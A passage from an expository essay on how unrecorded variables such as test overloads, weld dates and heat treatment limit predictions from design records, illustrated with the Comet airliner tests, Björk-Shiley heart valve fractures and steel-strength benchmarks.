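The stress swings by the same amount, but in the overloaded cabin the metal is in compression for almost all of the swing, which tends to hold cracks closed. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true effect was probably smaller. The court gave no figures and concluded only that an overload would markedly reduce the stress where it had been greatest.

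The FAA calls the change *cold-working*, which means deforming metal permanently without heating it. Cold-working also hardens metal, but Kobayashi and Terada attribute the longer life to the residual compression. They cite a comparison in which overloads made a specimen last four times as long.

The stretch at the corners was too small to see, so an inspector would have found the same windows, rivets and skin on the test section as on a new Comet. A model given their shapes would have had to make the same prediction for both. De Havilland's engineers were better placed because they knew the section's history. Their chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, told the inquiry that he had known an overload might lengthen the section's life, but thought the margin was large enough to allow for this. The court considered his judgement reasonable given what engineers knew in 1953.

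In principle, de Havilland could have given every Comet the same treatment without changing the drawing. The court noted that engineers sometimes deliberately overload structures to make them more resistant to fatigue, but warned of dangers in doing this to a pressure cabin.

### How much the overload explains

Later accounts are more confident than the court was that the overload explains the disparity. *Testing the Comet*, Bent's letter to an engineering magazine, presents it as the reason, and the FAA says it accounts for the 16,000 cycles "in large part". The court's report, from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, calls it "at any rate a partial explanation" and says there can be no direct proof.

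The weaker wording is justified, partly because the test section was only the front 26 feet of a cabin. A stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the critical windows and could have changed the stress around them. The test also applied only pressure loads, whereas aircraft in service also met gusts, landings and engine vibration. Percy Walker, the RAE's head of structures, suggested that even G-ALYU's 3,060 flights might correspond to about 2,500 in ordinary service.

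Supposedly identical structures also differ in how long they last, a variation engineers call *scatter*. Sheets of the same nominal thickness vary slightly, and so do rivet holes. The court accepted that at high stress the longest-lived example may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. Scatter alone could therefore explain the sixfold gap between 18,000 and 3,060 cycles, but probably not the twentyfold gap between 18,000 and 900.

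The same rule of thumb shows how little one test could establish. If the test section was one of the strongest, the weakest cabins might have lasted only 2,000 cycles, far short of the 10,000 that de Havilland wanted. If G-ALYU was one of the strongest, the weakest might have lasted 340 cycles. Asked at the inquiry for the safe life of a fuselage like G-ALYU's, Walker replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all", the *Press* reported in *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

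Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, was not fully convinced that fatigue had caused the crashes. He thought it improbable that two cabins would fail after about 1,000 flights if the average life was about 3,000. Walker said in evidence that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights were well within the usual scatter. Tye could not suggest another cause, and the court accepted fatigue for the Elba aircraft partly because investigators had ruled out everything else. The lost aircraft were also not a random sample, because the weakest cabins fail first. The FAA's statement that production Comets lasted only about 1,000 flights is more accurate for the two that crashed than for the fleet.

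A fifth fuselage helps separate these influences. G-ALYR had made 747 flights when researchers put it in a tank and cycled its cabin pressure between zero and P, without wing loads, to a total of 11,319 cycles. They repaired most cracks before the cabin could burst. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles, and by 6,042 it was about to grow uncontrollably.

| Fuselage | Highest pressure | Repeated loads | Cycles | Result |
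|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test section | 2P | Pressure only | About 18,000 | Fatigue failure at a window corner |
| G-ALYR | Below 2P | 747 flights, then pressure only | 6,042 | First crack close to bursting |
| G-ALYU | 1⅓P | 1,230 flights, then pressure and wing loads | 3,060 | Cabin burst |
| G-ALYP | 1⅓P | Service | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
| G-ALYY | 1⅓P | Service | 900 | Broke up near Naples, cause unproven |

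Only the overloaded section met the standard of 10,000 flights. G-ALYR lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. Atkinson and colleagues infer that loads other than pressure shorten a cabin's life appreciably, although they call their data meagre. With only one fuselage for each combination of loads, nobody can say exactly how much of any difference comes from the overload, the other loads or scatter.

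Scatter is easier to see within G-ALYR, where every corner went through the same number of pressure cycles. First cracks at its windows appeared between 5,248 and 10,016 cycles. Part of that spread came from the design, because windows near the wings tended to crack earlier. But matching corners on opposite sides of the cabin also differed. At the lower front corner of the third window, researchers found a crack at 5,248 cycles on the left and 6,901 on the right. At the upper front corner of the second window, the figures were 6,959 and 10,016. Another crack on the right side, also found at 6,901 cycles, started from an oversized rivet hole. The matching window on the left first cracked at 9,350 cycles, at a different corner.

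The contrast is wider at the aerial windows in the roof. G-ALYP first broke there after 1,290 flights, but the same windows on G-ALYR had no fatigue cracks after 11,319 cycles. G-ALYP had flown all its cycles in service. Its builders had also accidentally cracked the metal around these windows and drilled small holes to stop the cracks from spreading. The court thought the failure more probably began at the bolt hole, but it could not rule out one of those cracks as the origin.

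Adding a column for overloads to the dataset would therefore still leave much of the variation unexplained. Regular inspection would not easily have provided the missing information either. By the time a crack in G-ALYR was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of the life at that corner had been used up, and the researchers had stripped the paint to find cracks that small.

### What rounded windows can teach a model

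The Comet's fault was partly in its shape, which a design record does contain. Sharper corners concentrate stress. The window corners had a three-inch radius, and the average stress there was about 20% higher than at the corners of the escape hatches, which had a four-inch radius. During the inquiry, de Havilland told the court that it would use thicker skin and redesign the windows. The FAA reports that the Comet 1XB had oval windows. Rounded windows became normal on airliners.

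A generative model trained on the outer shapes of airliners built since then would draw rounded windows, even if it were given no information about fatigue and its dataset contained no stresses or flight counts. People hope for this when they train models on designs that worked, and here the hope is justified because the window's shape is a proxy for lower stress at its corners.

But the model would not learn why the windows are round. Designers stopped proposing square windows after reading about the Comet, which changed the proposal distribution p(x), so the dataset would contain few square windows, safe or unsafe. A model trained only on later survivors could not distinguish a dangerous shape from one that had merely gone out of fashion.

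A model trained only on outer shapes also could not learn how rounded a corner needs to be, because that depends on the cabin pressure, the skin thickness and the finish of the rivet holes. Even within the Comet, corner radius did not predict where a cabin would fail first. The windows had tighter corners and higher measured stress than the escape hatches, but G-ALYU burst from a hatch. If the dataset included thickness and working pressure, a model could learn more about typical stresses, but it would still have no information about an oversize hole in a particular aircraft.

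Later airliners also survived for reasons that have little to do with their windows. Boeing designed the 707 so that if one part failed, others could carry its load, and so that the structure would stop or turn a growing crack. A detailed structural model would include some of these features, but a model of the outer shape would not. Current standards also rely on inspections at set intervals, which no drawing of the fuselage shows. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage because nobody had detected that layers of its skin had come unstuck and been damaged by fatigue. A model of the 737's outer shape would be the same before and after this damage.

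The response to the Comet accidents included new test requirements as well as redesigned windows. According to the FAA, British rules revised on 1 July 1956 required a fatigue test on a whole cabin that had not already been used in strength tests. This prevents an earlier overload from giving the test cabin a longer life than the aircraft it represents, and using a whole cabin also removes the problem of the bulkhead. Bent describes the modern practice as using two test items, one for strength and one for fatigue. Neither the rule nor the second test item changes the shape of the production aircraft.

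## Manufacturing defects: the Björk-Shiley heart valve

Five Comet fuselages were too few to show how much of the difference between them came from the loads, the factory or chance. There is far more data on the Björk-Shiley convexo-concave valve, an artificial heart valve from the 1980s. The Californian company Shiley made these valves to a small number of drawings, and surgeons implanted about 86,000 of them. Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues (2005), in *Twenty-five-year experience with the Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valve*, counted 633 reported fractures by December 2003. Researchers followed thousands of the patients for years and had factory records for many of their valves, so they could test how much a valve's production history adds to a prediction of fracture based on its drawing alone.

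### How the strut broke

The valve is a metal ring with a carbon-coated disc inside. At each heartbeat the disc tilts open to let blood through and then shut, and a metal strut on each side keeps it in the ring. This model's disc had one convex and one concave face, a change intended to reduce the pressure lost as blood passes through the valve. The outlet strut, on the downstream side, is a small loop with two legs that Shiley's workers welded to the ring.

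At 70 beats a minute, a valve closes about 37 million times a year. *Prediction of Failure in Existing Heart Valve Designs* (Koppenhoefer, Crompton and Dydo, 2007) puts the design requirement at more than a billion cycles over 40 years. Fatigue is therefore a central concern, as it was for the Comet's cabin. A laboratory study, *Pressure distribution near the occluders and impact forces*, measured the load on the outlet strut as the disc closed. The disc tended to rotate too far and push against the strut, and one leg of the strut took up to 25% more load than the other.

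That matches how most of the failed valves broke. One leg cracked through first. The other still held the disc, and the patient might notice nothing. When the second leg broke, the disc escaped and the valve could no longer close. About two-thirds of these fractures killed the patient, according to *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994), a letter from the American consumer group Public Citizen to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

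### The drawing, the factory and the patient

The known risk factors come from the valve's drawing, the factory's records and the patient. The drawing gives the valve's diameter and its opening angle, which is how far the disc tilts. Shiley made 60-degree and 70-degree versions. The factory's records give the date of the weld, the welder and the shop order, which is the batch in which the valve was made. The patient's age and body size are in neither the drawing nor the factory's records.

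In *Welder identity, weld date, and the risk of outlet strut fracture*, Kallewaard, Algra and Van Der Graaf (1996) studied all 2,266 Dutch recipients of the valve, who had 2,534 valves in total and were followed for an average of 9.4 years. They documented 46 fractures. Among 60-degree valves, those that Shiley welded from 1981 to 1984 fractured at a rate of 0.22 per 100 person-years (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34), compared with 0.04 (0.01 to 0.10) for those welded earlier.

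The British figures show a similar pattern. Omar, Morton and colleagues (2001), in *Outlet strut fracture of Björk-Shiley convexo concave heart valves*, followed 2,977 patients with 3,325 valves over 18 years and recorded 56 fractures. Of these, 43 were in the mitral position, where the valve controls flow into the heart's main pumping chamber, and 13 in the aortic position, at that chamber's exit. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

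| Source of the information | Difference between valves or patients | Effect on the fracture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Made in 1981–84 rather than earlier | 4 times as high (2 to 12) |
| Factory | Fracture rate of other valves in the batch higher by one unit | 40% higher (20% to 50%) |
| Patient | One year older | 4% lower (2% to 6%) |
| Patient | Body surface area larger by 0.5 square metres | 5 times as high (2 to 13) |

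The risk falls by 4% with each year of age, so a patient 20 years older than another has less than half the risk. Half a square metre of body surface is roughly the difference between a small adult and a large one. A bigger or younger person's heart may load the strut harder, although these estimates do not test that explanation. Size and age are easy to record, unlike many of the genetic differences that change how patients respond to a drug.

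Valve size also mattered in the British data, but its effect changed over time. The extra risk of the 31 mm and 33 mm valves, which were mainly mitral, shrank, while that of the 23 mm valves, which were almost all aortic, grew.

The best numbers on the opening angle come from the settlement of a lawsuit that patients brought against Shiley's parent company, Pfizer. An independent panel of experts decided which patients should receive money for a replacement operation. Its guidelines (Bowling v. Pfizer Supervisory Panel, 2003) started from a yearly fracture risk of 0.094% for a 35-year-old with a 60-degree valve and 0.79% for one with a 70-degree valve, then adjusted for other factors. The second risk is more than eight times the first, but this ratio is only a rough measure of the angle's effect because the two baselines may refer to somewhat different valves. Blot and colleagues also rank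 angle and size as the valve characteristics with the strongest effects on fracture risk, ahead of other manufacturing variables.

### What a model of the drawing could learn

Suppose a model is trained on each valve's angle, size and intended position, along with whether it broke. With enough valves, it would learn that 70-degree valves break more often than 60-degree ones, and that large mitral valves are among the most likely to break. This ranking is correct, and a surgeon who followed it would have avoided the most dangerous versions without knowing anything about the factory.

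But the model would give the same risk to every valve made to one drawing, even though fracture risk varied with when a valve was welded. FDA's *Important Information on Shiley C-C Valve Fractures* (1992), a letter to doctors, gives separate figures by welding date for 60-degree mitral valves between 29 and 33 mm across, whose design records would be nearly identical. Using an earlier Dutch study, the agency calculated a yearly fracture risk of 25 in 10,000 for valves welded before February 1981, and 109 in 10,000 for those welded from then until June 1982. (One line of the letter ends the period in June 1981, but the rest shows that this is a slip.) For later valves the agency gave 9 in 10,000, which may be too low because it came from older estimates, and the Dutch study had found risks about four times as high as previously assumed.

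If equal numbers of valves came from the first two periods, the model would learn their average rate, 67 in 10,000. This is nearly three times the rate for the earlier valves and about 40% below the rate for the later ones.

The error could change a patient's treatment, because the only way to remove the risk is another heart operation. The settlement panel estimated a 6% chance of death or serious lasting harm for a 58-year-old in otherwise good health. It also assumed that a valve's yearly fracture risk falls by 5.9% each year. A risk that starts at r and shrinks at that pace adds up to at most r/0.059 over a lifetime:

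- about 4% for valves welded before February 1981;
- about 18% for valves welded between February 1981 and June 1982;
- about 11% at the model's average.

Comparing the 6% with the average favors replacing all the valves, while comparing it with the separate figures favors replacing only those in the second group. This comparison is crude, because many patients would die of something else first, and the risk of an operation is immediate while a fracture may be decades away. The panel compared life expectancies instead and concluded that the large majority of patients were better off keeping their valves. The FDA had likewise suggested considering replacement only for the February 1981 to June 1982 group, about 2,200 people in the United States.

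The panel's rules also show how useful the factory records were. With a valve's serial number, an administrator could look up its weld date, welder, shop order and any rework, and adjust the risk for each. Without the number, patients with a mitral valve generally qualified only if they were under 35 and had a valve of at least 29 mm implanted before April 1984.

Even valves with the same finished angle could have been made differently. In *Single-leg strut fractures in explanted Björk-Shiley valves* (1994), a *Lancet* paper that Public Citizen enclosed, de Mol, Kallewaard and colleagues explain that Shiley made its first large 70-degree valves by modifying 60-degree valves, and made the next group as 70-degree valves from the start. The yearly fracture risk was 1.4% for the modified valves and 0.9% for the others.

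De Mol and colleagues examined 24 valves removed from 22 patients who had shown no signs of a defective valve. Seven valves had one broken leg. One of these was a 27 mm, 70-degree aortic valve from a 66-year-old, which surgeons following the guidance of the time would have left in place. The team argued that estimating individual risk from such group statistics is valid only if the fault lies in the design alone. They were right that the average would not have identified this valve, but their claim goes too far, because a group average can still be accurate for the group.

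Public Citizen took the seven broken legs as evidence that the valves were far more dangerous than people had believed. The sample was small and consisted of the first valves that patients submitted for expert examination to support compensation claims, so it may have been less random than de Mol and colleagues thought. *Radiographic detection of single strut leg separations* (Chandler, Hirsch and colleagues, 1996) reports X-rays of 828 mitral valves. Surgery confirmed a broken leg in 24 of them, or about 3%. X-rays can miss a leg that has cracked through without moving, so the true share was probably higher than 3%, but it could have been far below 29%.

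Some of the labels were probably wrong too. A broken aortic valve often killed the patient before they reached hospital, and few doctors ordered an autopsy. De Mol and colleagues suspected that many aortic fractures went unreported for these reasons, and Public Citizen added that doctors could mistake a fracture for a heart attack because the symptoms are similar. A model trained on the reported fractures would predict that aortic valves break less often than mitral ones, but the reports would not be enough to work out how much of that difference came from missed fractures.

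### A date that predicts without explaining

Shiley used production dates to decide which valves to recall. *Late strut fracture in a Björk-Shiley valve prosthesis (current series)* (Sacks, Northeast and Watkins, 1984) reported that large valves made between February 1981 and March 1982 had a predicted fracture rate three times that of other valves, and that the company had recalled those not yet implanted. Another recall covered valves of the same sizes made between March and June 1982 (*Firm Recalls Heart Valves Blamed for Deaths of 14*, Los Angeles Times). Smaller valves showed a similar pattern. *Outlet-Strut Fracture and Disc Embolization* (Montero, Burgos and colleagues, 1989) reported three fractures among 899 implantations, all from lots implanted in 1981 and 1982.

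The time valves had spent in patients probably explains little of the date effect. Older valves had been implanted for longer, and fracture rates fall with time, but at the panel's 5.9% a year, a few extra years would account for only a small part of the fivefold difference in the Dutch data. It is much less clear what happened in the factory.

One theory was that a particular welder was at fault. De Mol and colleagues could identify the welder for 20 of their 24 valves. Six of the ten valves welded by employee 2295 had a broken leg, compared with one of the ten welded by others. If the welder made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 6% of the time. In 1991 the FDA had also drawn attention to a group of large mitral valves that apparently came from a single operator.

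Kallewaard and colleagues tested the theory on the whole Dutch cohort. After allowing for the other risk factors, they found no statistically significant differences between welders and concluded that the welder's identity did not contribute to the risk. They had little data for such a firm conclusion, because they knew the welder for only 52% of the valves. If fractures were equally common in valves with and without a known welder, about 24 of the 46 fractures were available to compare all the welders. The settlement panel, using a worldwide database of nearly 86,000 valves, later included the welder among its significant risk factors.

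The two results are compatible if the welder had a modest effect that the Dutch study was too small to detect. Even then, the welder's technique might not be the cause, because the welder may have handled a riskier mix of valves or used a worse machine. The records may also have been unreliable. Public Citizen described the suspect valves as welded, "or at least purportedly welded", by employee 2295.

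Another theory was that the metal in the weld was at fault. *Strut Fracture in the New Bjørk Shiley Mitral Valve Prosthesis* (1981) described a patient who died three months after her operation, and attributed the fracture to deposits that had made the metal brittle. Intact valves may contain the same deposits, so finding them in one broken valve does not show that they caused the fracture.

Wenzel (1999), in *Welding metallurgy's putative influence on Bjork-Shiley convexo-concave valve outlet strut failures*, made that comparison with 60 valves, some broken and some intact, by cutting through each weld and examining it under a microscope. Every fracture showed marks of fatigue and began on the inflow side of the strut. The load stretches the metal on that side and only compresses it on the outflow side. Patches where the alloy's elements had separated appeared in 40% of the welds, but they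 were more common in the intact valves, always lay on the outflow side and were usually away from the crack. Tiny pores appeared in 15% of the welds, equally often in broken and intact valves. When the first leg of a strut broke, the break started outside the weld in 22% of cases.

Wenzel found only one weld feature that might have contributed to a fracture, a hole 0.038 mm wide on the inflow side of one valve. This is strong evidence that the flaws blamed in earlier reports did not cause the fractures. Manufacturing could still have contributed, since the fit between disc and strut or the angle at which the legs met the ring could also have varied, and a section through the weld would not necessarily show it. Koppenhoefer and colleagues concluded that a small subset of valves may operate close to the boundary between safe use and failure, and that cracks formed under certain conditions in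 the patient's body. If so, a slightly worse valve might break in one person and last for decades in another, and no single flaw would distinguish the broken valves from the sound ones.

The weld date is therefore a proxy for something that nobody has identified, and a weak one for any individual valve. At the Dutch rates, about 98% of the 60-degree valves from 1981–84 would last 9.4 years, compared with about 99.6% of the earlier ones. The difference is less than two percentage points, although that is enough to justify a recall.

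The date is much less useful for judging valves not yet made. A model that learned to predict a higher risk for valves made in 1981–84 would have no basis for judging one made in 1990. A shop order's fracture rate becomes informative only after some of its valves have broken. An engineer also couldn't tell from either number what to change. The dates are consistent with a need to retrain a welder, replace a machine or adjust the disc, much as the bracket data were consistent with both deep flaws and heavy loads.

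*Revision aortic valve replacement with a Perceval sutureless valve* recounts that the fractures led to a new valve, the monostrut, with the strut and ring made as one piece. This remedy did not depend on which theory about the weld was right. The change does appear on a drawing, so a model trained on later valves could copy it, just as a model trained on later airliners could copy their rounded windows.

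### Contaminated powder in jet-engine disks

Engineers did find the cause of a more recent defect, in Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, which powers the Airbus A320neo and other airliners. Some of the rotating disks that hold the engine's blades are forged from compacted metal powder. In July 2023, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, disclosed that powder produced between late 2015 and 2021 might contain microscopic contamination, which can start a fatigue crack. A disk made from contaminated powder has the same drawing and nominal composition as one made from clean powder.

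Engineers can use the production date to identify the suspect disks, as with the valves, but not to predict which of them will crack. Because engineers know what to look for, they can inspect each disk with ultrasound, and the manufacturer can clean up its powder without redesigning the part.

The inspections are slow because mechanics have to remove the engine and take it apart to reach the disks. The recall has grounded hundreds of aircraft worldwide, according to FlightGlobal's *Pratt & Whitney's GTF deliveries increased 6% in 2025*. The company expects groundings of one affected type, Embraer's E-Jet E2, to stop by the end of 2026, but FlightGlobal's *Pratt & Whitney targets end of decade for full GTF recovery* reports that the wider recovery will take until about 2030.

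## Processing history: steel strength predicted from composition

The heat treatment of steel is deliberate, unlike a bad weld or a contaminated batch of powder. Steelmakers choose the temperatures, usually write them down, and know roughly what strength to expect. But a popular benchmark for predicting the strength of steel gives a model only the composition. Steel is therefore a good case for measuring how much a missing variable worsens predictions, because someone could in principle add the heat treatment data back.

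### What heat does to a fixed composition

The steel called 4140 contains about 0.4% carbon and 1% chromium. Above roughly 800 °C, its iron atoms rearrange into a form called austenite, which dissolves the carbon. If the steel cools slowly, the carbon separates into particles and layers of iron carbide, and the metal between them stays soft. Plunging the hot steel into oil or water, which is called *quenching*, traps the carbon before it can separate. The iron then rearranges around the carbon into a strained, very fine structure called martensite.

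Metal stretches permanently when small faults in its crystals, called dislocations, move through it. Martensite obstructs them, which makes it strong but brittle. *Tempering* means reheating the quenched steel to a temperature too low for austenite to form. Some carbon then leaves the strained iron and forms small carbide particles, and dislocations can move more easily. Tempering at a higher temperature takes this further, so the steel becomes weaker but stretches more before it breaks.

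*Shigley's Mechanical Engineering Design*, a standard textbook, lists typical yield strengths for quenched and tempered 4140 steel. Yield strength is the stress at which the metal begins to stretch permanently. One megapascal (MPa) is about 145 psi.

| Tempering temperature | Yield strength | Stretch before breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 205 °C | 1,640 MPa | 8% |
| 315 °C | 1,430 MPa | 9% |
| 425 °C | 1,140 MPa | 13% |
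| 540 °C | 834 MPa | 18% |
| 650 °C | 655 MPa | 22% |

Suppose a buyer accepts only steel with a yield strength of at least 1,000 MPa. This minimum is the survival filter, the composition is x, and the tempering temperature is u. Steel tempered at 425 °C or below passes, and steel tempered at 540 °C or above fails. A straight line between the two nearest values puts the boundary at about 480 °C, but a dataset of compositions and pass labels contains no temperatures. If a workshop used the five tempers equally often, the pass probability of 4140 would be 60%, and even the best classifier would misclassify 40% of the pieces.

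Many parts also need some ductility. If the buyer asks for a strength of at least 800 MPa and at least 15% elongation, only the steel tempered at 540 °C passes. The three cooler tempers leave it too brittle, and the hottest leaves it too weak. If a record lists 4140 as a failure, the temper may have been too hot or too cold, and these errors need opposite corrections.

Other heat treatments have effects of different sizes. Steel held at an intermediate temperature while it cools can form bainite, another fine structure. *Experimentally validated process-microstructure-property relations of bainitic steels derived from phase-field simulations* (2026) reports a yield strength of 667 MPa after a hold at 450 °C and 765 MPa after a hold at 400 °C. The study attributes the gain to a finer structure and a larger share of the stronger constituent. But *Microstructural evolution during isothermal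 tempering of a highly supersaturated metastable austenitic state* (2026) reports that interrupting the quench of a high-speed steel with a hold at 520 °C raised its Vickers hardness only from 877 to 899, with an uncertainty of 11 or 12 points on each figure. How much information a dataset loses by omitting heat treatment therefore depends on which steels it includes and how much their treatments varied.

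### Composition alone

*Benchmarking Materials Property Prediction Methods* (Dunn, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Matbench, a set of 13 prediction tasks. Its steel task has 312 entries, each with a composition and a measured yield strength. *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A* (2024), which tested language models on this task, prints part of one entry. The composition begins with fractions of 0.682 for iron, 0.00925 for carbon and 0.000101 for manganese, and the yield strength is 1,314.2 MPa.

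The entries came from the data company Citrine Informatics. *Statistical Embeddings for Similarity, Retrieval, and Interpretable Alignment of Numeric Tabular Datasets* (2026) describes a Citrine table of steels that has columns for the temperature of each mechanical test, but none for the temperature at which the steel was treated. *Mechanical properties of some steels* (Conduit, 2022) likewise describes 312 alloys only by their composition and mechanical properties.

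Researchers still use the steel task. *Auto Research for Materials* (2026), for instance, tests automated research workflows on it. Hacking Materials' *MatBench v0.1 benchmark* lists an average error of 95.2 MPa for Automatminer, the reference program that Dunn and colleagues published with the benchmark. On Materials Project's *Leaderboard*, the best general-purpose program is now MODNet, a neural network with an average error of 87.8 MPa.

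That is about 6% of a typical strength, but some predictions are much further off. The benchmark divides the steels into five groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the other four. MODNet's average error ranges from 72 to 104 MPa across the groups, and its worst prediction is off by 1,121 MPa, according to Materials Project's *matbench_v0.1*. A difference in heat treatment could produce an error of that size, since the values for 4140 span almost 1,000 MPa, but so could a composition unlike any of the other steels.

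An average error of 88 MPa is surprisingly low given how much tempering changes the strength of 4140. If a test set consisted of 4140 in all five tempers, the best single guess would be the middle value, 1,140 MPa, and the average error would be 316 MPa. The strength of most Matbench steels can't vary that much at a fixed composition. This is probably because metallurgists design many steels for a particular treatment, so composition partly indicates processing. Data cleaning may also have removed the variation.

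### Adding two temperatures

*SteelBench v1.0* (2026) records some of what Matbench omits. It has 1,636 samples from 594 grades of steel. Its eleven inputs are the percentages of nine elements, the temperature to which the steel was heated before quenching (the austenitizing temperature) and the tempering temperature. One version has only the values reported in the original sources, and the other fills in missing heat-treatment values from documented assumptions. The filled-in values help programs that need complete rows, but they are guesses about how the steel was treated. A value guessed from the composition alone adds no information beyond the composition.

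*SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reports root-mean-square errors for two common machine-learning methods, gradient boosting and CatBoost, in predicting tensile strength. Tensile strength is the highest stress that a sample bears before it breaks. Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight than a plain average does. The last column shows the share of measurements that fell within intervals meant to contain 90% of them.

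| Steels in the test | Gradient boosting | CatBoost | Measurements inside the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 114 MPa | 113 MPa | 91.0% |
| Grades absent from training | 175 MPa | 165 MPa | 83.1% |
| Families absent from training | 218 MPa | 186 MPa | 76.1% |
| Sources absent from training | 277 MPa | 287 MPa | 37.6% |

With a random split, the training data usually include other samples of the same grade or from the same source. The error is about two and a half times as large when the training data include nothing from the test sample's source. Laboratories and handbooks may differ in how long they hold the steel at temperature, how thick their samples are and how fast they quench them, and the eleven inputs include none of these details. Such differences could explain much of the increase. But Volkov and colleagues caution that each way of splitting the data also changes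 the mix of steels, so the table does not isolate a physical cause.

The intervals average 378 MPa wide for random records and 412 MPa for new sources, so an engineer could hardly tell from the width that the intervals for new sources miss the true value more than 60% of the time. In a harsher test, the team trained three models on 2,219 records and tested them on 60 laboratory measurements. All three did much worse than guessing the average of those 60 values every time.

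These failures matter to a buyer who needs a minimum strength. SteelAgent, which Volkov and colleagues built on such models, converts a prediction interval into a probability that the steel meets that minimum. For quenched and tempered 4340 steel, it predicted a tensile strength of 1,746 MPa, with a 90% interval from 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. If the errors are normally distributed, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 121 MPa and an 89% chance of reaching 1,600 MPa. This is an estimate of the pass probability π(x) for a record that now includes some heat treatment. Volkov and colleagues have not checked such estimates against real passes and failures, and the interval may be badly wrong at a new source.

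The direct way to measure what the two temperatures contribute would be to train the same model on the same steels with and without them, but neither benchmark has a published result of this kind. In the closest experiment, Volkov and colleagues added quantities that metallurgists calculate from a steel's composition and heat treatment, such as the temperature at which martensite begins to form. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With whole families held out, adding these quantities improved gradient boosting from −0.03 to 0.22 but lowered CatBoost from 0.24 to 0.10.

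That experiment measures how much quantities calculated from a formula help prediction. They depend only on recorded numbers, so they contain no new information about the unrecorded variables. A flexible model could learn them from unlimited data, but with 1,636 samples, supplying them can make its predictions better or worse.

Comparing Matbench's error of 88 MPa with SteelBench's 113 MPa doesn't answer the question either, because the benchmarks contain different steels, predict different kinds of strength and measure error differently. In *Comparison of semi-empirical models, symbolic regression, and machine learning approaches*, Millner, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) predicted the strength of steel coils from both composition and process parameters, but they were comparing types of model. The data for a direct test exist. In *A database of mechanical properties of steels*, Birbilis,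 Ghorbani and Zhao (2025) list 3,234 steels with their compositions and sort their processing into 12 groups.

### Estimating the unexplained share

Even without any processing data, repeated compositions can show how much a composition leaves unexplained. The variance of strength y divides into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) + E[Var(y|x)]

The term Var(E[y|x]) is the variance in average strength across compositions, which a perfect model given only composition would account for. The term E[Var(y|x)] is the average variance in strength among samples with the same composition, which no such model can account for.

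Imagine three steels, each tested three times after different treatments:

| Steel | Measured strengths | Average | Variance within the steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600, 800 and 1,000 MPa | 800 MPa | 26,667 |
| Q | 900, 1,000 and 1,100 MPa | 1,000 MPa | 6,667 |
| R | 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 MPa | 1,200 MPa | 6,667 |

The average variance within a steel is 13,333, and the variance between the three averages is 26,667. They add up to 40,000, the variance of all nine measurements, so one third of the variation lies within compositions. If these nine values were the whole population, a model that predicted strength from composition alone could not achieve an R² above two thirds or a root-mean-square error below √13,333, or about 115 MPa.

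With only three tests per steel, this calculation understates the unexplained variance, because it measures deviations from an average of the same three values. The usual correction divides the sum of squared deviations within each steel by two instead of three, which raises the variance within compositions to 20,000. Part of the variance between the averages also comes from variation within the steels, and removing that part leaves 33,333. The unexplained share is then 37.5%, and the lowest possible error is about 141 MPa.

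Besides the effects of heat treatment, the unexplained share includes measurement error, differences in sample thickness and anything else that varied while the composition stayed the same. Batches of a grade also differ slightly in composition, so exact repeats may be rare, and an analyst who groups similar batches will count some effects of composition as unexplained. Steels that appear many times in a dataset may also be the ones that people treat in many ways, so a share estimated from them may be too high for other steels.

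SteelBench averages nearly three samples per grade, which is enough to make a rough version of this estimate and then see how much of the variation within grades the tempering temperature explains. Volkov and colleagues do not report such a split.

### How cleaning can remove the evidence

The same estimate may be impossible on Matbench. Hacking Materials describes the steel set as "Deduplicated" but does not give the rule. Dunn and colleagues list only one change they made to the steel data, removing every column except composition and yield strength. The duplicates had already been removed from the source set. Its entry in Hacking Materials' *Table of Datasets* lists de-duplication as part of the cleaning, again without a rule.

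Deleting a second copy of the same measurement does no harm, but merging different measurements of one composition hides the variation between them. If someone replaced the nine results for steels P, Q and R with their averages, the dataset would have three records, with strengths of 800, 1,000 and 1,200 MPa. The variance within compositions would be zero, and composition would seem to determine strength exactly. A model that reproduced the three averages would score perfectly on the merged data but still be wrong by 200 MPa for two of the three samples of steel P.

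Keeping one measurement per composition and discarding the others also hides the problem. The remaining strengths still depend on how each sample was treated, but nothing in the data distinguishes the effect of a treatment from an unusual effect of composition.

Dunn and colleagues do state how they handled repeated compositions in three other Matbench tasks. For predicting the band gap, an electronic property that separates metals from insulators, they removed any composition whose reported values differed by more than 0.1 electronvolts, and otherwise kept the value closest to the average. For classifying compositions as metals or non-metals, they required every composition to have a consistent label. For predicting which alloys can form a glass, they removed every composition with conflicting results.

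Whether a molten alloy becomes a glass depends on its composition and how fast it cools. An alloy that formed a glass in one experiment and crystallized in another has a pass probability strictly between 0 and 1. Removing such alloys leaves those for which the unrecorded cooling rate made no visible difference. The source set had 7,191 entries and the Matbench task has 5,680, although some of the removed entries were presumably repeats that agreed. The cleaning is reasonable for a benchmark that compares algorithms, because contradictory labels would lower all their scores. But a high score on the cleaned set overstates how well composition predicts the result of the next experiment.

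### When composition determines structure

Omitting structure from a record doesn't always reduce prediction accuracy much. *What Information is Necessary and Sufficient to Predict Materials Properties* (Tian, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) compared models given only a crystal's composition with models also given the positions of its atoms. It used computed properties from the Materials Project database and divided the compounds by stability, counting a compound as stable if its energy was within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the most stable arrangement of the same elements.

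For stable compounds, the better composition-only model and the better structure-based model had errors within about 20% of each other on formation energy, band gap and two measures of stiffness. Density was an exception, because it depends directly on how much space the atoms occupy. For unstable compounds, knowing the structure often helped much more. Tian and colleagues suggest that the composition of a stable compound largely determines its structure. In the formal argument's notation, u = h(x), so a model does not need a separate column for u.

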